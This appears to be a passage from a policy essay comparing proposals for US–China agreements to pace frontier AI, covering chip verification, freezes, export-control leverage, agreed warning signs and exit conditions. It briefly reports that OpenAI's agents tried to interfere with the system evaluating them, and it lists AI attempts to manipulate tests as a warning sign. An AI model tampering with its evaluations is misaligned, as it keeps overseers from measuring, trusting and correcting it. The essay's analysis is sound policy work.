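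*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a second objection, calling the plan half a deal because it explains in detail how to make compute visible but has no procedures for making decisions. This gap is serious because the two governments would probably fight hardest over how fast the ceiling rises, which determines when the leader loses its lead.

Some chips would also stay hidden. The AI Futures Project expects 98.5% of all chips to be located and estimates that a country would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage with the remaining 1.5%. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, as Gan assumes, research with 1.5% of the chips would run at about an eighth of full speed, so 18 months of full-speed work would take 12 years. Better algorithms would shorten that time, especially if companies had to publish them.

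Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an old and simple idea, an arms control deal that gives both countries time to make their systems safe. The AI Futures Project has mostly added mechanisms for monitoring chips, and the countries still have to negotiate what each will give up, which is harder.

### A halt led by two countries

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is closer to a freeze. It would ban new training at the scale of today's leading models but leave existing systems in use, so the United States would at first keep its better systems. Scher and colleagues nevertheless count the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks, presumably because the United States could no longer extend it.

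An Executive Council would run the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members, and other states important to AI development could join. Each of the two could do its own checks instead of relying on a neutral body. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later allow more uses with fewer inspections. The agreement would take effect in stages, from present conditions to the full halt. This would let each government test the other before giving up much, but it would also let either one stop halfway, after declaring its own chips.

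States outside the agreement are a particular problem for a halt. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries paused together without involving anyone else, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years, but the halt might have to last for decades.

They therefore want nearly every state to join. The coalition would offer reluctant governments security and access to AI infrastructure, threaten them with sanctions and visa bans, and disrupt dangerous projects if necessary. This might work for a few years, since a newcomer would need chips from a supply chain the members control. Over decades, chipmaking could spread and the two leading members could fall out over something else. Finke suggests that an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members could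 give them legal grounds to leave, because international law allows withdrawal after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances.

### Threatening to slow the follower

In October 2026 Goldstein and Salib argued that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently second, so Washington must be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual one. Under their proposal, China would agree to pace its development, and the United States would refrain from throttling it. Chip restrictions are the obvious means of pressure, since the United States controls much of the supply.

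In the earlier example, a risk-averse China refuses a truce that gives it 30 of the 100 units of wealth and power if it puts its chance of winning a race at 60%. Washington could change that answer by threatening to cut China's chance below 55%, or by offering it more than 36 units. Washington seems to give up less by making the threat, but China has to believe that Washington can carry it out and will drop it once China complies.

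China wants relief from US export controls, but the pressure they put on it is probably temporary. Before the September summit, its clearest request was for looser controls, and it had separately asked for access to advanced memory, according to *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*, a Tech Trenches newsletter that draws partly on press reports. The newsletter also says Beijing has reduced its reliance on American chips by telling companies to pause orders for H200s and steering them to Chinese chips, while some local governments subsidised data centres that switched. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* says China still depends on American chips, which is why people smuggle them, but is investing heavily in its own industry.

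A threat may also harden the follower's position. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recounts how American concern about AI misuse in general narrowed to a focus on China before the export controls of October 2022. Officials in Beijing who remember that history may reasonably expect more restrictions whether or not they sign. GZERO Media expects Congress to add export controls to the annual defence bill, which would make them harder to trade away. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, says Washington must either bargain with its controls or enforce them robustly, but will probably do something in between. That would be a problem for Goldstein and Salib's proposal, which needs controls that are both severe and negotiable.

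Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* judges that Beijing has little willingness to make and keep strong safety commitments, and favours narrow talks with maximum pressure. If that is right, pressure might get Beijing to sign an agreement but not to comply with it. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* handles this problem better by recommending both a longer American lead, to increase leverage, and faster work on verification, so that countries that distrust each other can still make agreements.

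### Agreeing on when to brake

Wagman, who used to head Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, would not negotiate a speed limit at all. The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs, and specified kinds of development would slow or stop when the signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up. The signs could include:

- AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research by themselves
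- increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests
- sharp movement toward dangerous biological or cyber capabilities
- unusual increases in the use of compute
- methods that make it much harder for people to see what a system is doing.

These terms are attractive because the two governments need only agree that losing control of frontier AI would be bad for both. Neither has to share the other's values or accept a permanent cap.

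Wagman's pact avoids the question of speed, but it would still have to settle who stays ahead. Suppose the warning sign appears at a score of 105, which the leader reaches in about four months and the follower in about ten. If each country stops only at its own warning, the rule works like a ceiling and the follower catches up. If both must stop at the leader's warning, the rule works like a freeze, with the leader at 105 and the follower at 98. The two governments are already divided over whether the follower should be allowed to catch up.

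The signs would also appear first inside laboratories, where a rival cannot see them. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and asks that cheating be detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, to make compliance rational. She notes that in July OpenAI's agents tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. That already resembles one of her signs, so the two governments would have to decide on the first day whether to slow down or to set a higher threshold for doing so.

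### Slowing down without a deal

Dario Amodei's September 2026 call for "pacing the frontier" has three levels, as Wagman summarises it. Companies would slow down internally, then companies and governments would coordinate, and finally the effort would expand globally to include China. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies. Wagman thinks the global level is by far the hardest and may determine whether the other two can work, because evaluators in American laboratories cannot tell the US government what China is doing. The plan is also weak as a bargain with China because Amodei wants democracies to keep the largest lead they can.

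ChinaTalk disagrees that the first steps depend on China. It estimates that Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice the present lag, if Chinese developers could not follow American work so closely. If American companies held back each new model for six more months of safety tests, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the balance might hardly change. Cutting American compute would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Vagle (2026) also argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who expect pacing to let China win misread Beijing's capabilities.

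These estimates are plausible but uncertain. Nobody can measure directly how much Chinese developers have gained from American ones, and ChinaTalk itself calls the evidence on distillation scarce. American companies now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. But a developer who uses a model for programming can still see the code it writes and the actions it takes. Programming is the skill that most helps AI to build better AI, and according to ChinaTalk it is also where China has copied most and is closest to the United States.

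If American companies can slow down alone, Washington needs Beijing's consent less and could hold out for better terms. But slowing down alone would at most gain time, because a Chinese company could still build a system that nobody can control, some months later than an American one would have. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) suggested starting smaller, by using the autumn dialogue to define urgent safety concerns, share research and explore pacing. Neither side would have to give anything up, and the talks could reveal whether the two governments fear the same events.

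### How the limits would end

A government will hesitate to accept limits if it does not know when they will be lifted. Finke uses "relaxation condition" for any condition that raises the limit and "termination condition" for one that ends the agreement permanently. None of the arms control and environmental treaties in Finke's survey gives specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly explain how a single member can leave.

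A good condition would be accurate: it would reflect whether the danger has fallen, even when companies with money at stake try to satisfy it only on paper. It would also leave governments enough sovereignty, be easy to verify, and have worked in earlier treaties. Finke ranks these qualities in that order, assuming that both governments fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s and that the United States is about seven months ahead.

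No condition has all four. If the limits last until every party agrees to lift them, nobody can dispute whether the condition has been met, but the limits may outlive the danger and members have little freedom to leave. A fixed date is equally clear and has good precedents, but developers may spend the time preparing to advance rapidly once the limits end. If compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, they would have 16 times as much after a two-year pause. A council of experts could judge whether the danger had passed, but governments might disagree with it about which risks count or how cautious to be. Alternatively, the limits could end once the council confirmed that researchers had solved a published list of problems, such as how to prove mathematically that a system meets its safety requirements.

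Finke recommends limits that last for a fixed period, after which an organisation created at the start would specify the conditions for safe development. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. The fixed period would give researchers time to learn what safety requires, but governments would have to sign without knowing what the conditions would be. They would probably fight over the organisation's membership instead of the conditions.

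A leader and a follower are likely to want different conditions for ending the limits. Finke expects a larger gap to favour accuracy over verifiability and precedent, provided the leader is mainly concerned with reducing risk. Under a freeze at 100 and 93, the leader can wait for convincing proof of safety because it stays ahead in the meantime. The follower has reason to fear that the experts will always find another problem, so it would prefer a fixed end date. Under a shared ceiling, these preferences could reverse once the follower catches up. The old leader, with far more compute, would gain from an early end, while the follower would be content to stay level. Negotiators therefore have to settle the exit conditions and the limits together.

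Plan A aims to finish within a decade or two, partly because agreements between rivals tend to break down, and partly because, over time, hidden projects advance and better algorithms let smaller sites train dangerous systems. It would lift the limits once people are very certain that AI systems are safe, perhaps around 2040. That condition is sound in principle, but two governments could easily disagree about whether they have met it.

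Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, which is shorter than in most international agreements. The period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, and should let members stay ahead of an outsider that has just obtained enough chips. It gives less protection against another member. A follower at 93 that developed as fast as it could once its notice expired would need at least six more months to reach 100, so the leader would have at least ten months' warning. If the two were level, either could move ahead as soon as its notice expired, so the other would have only four months' warning.
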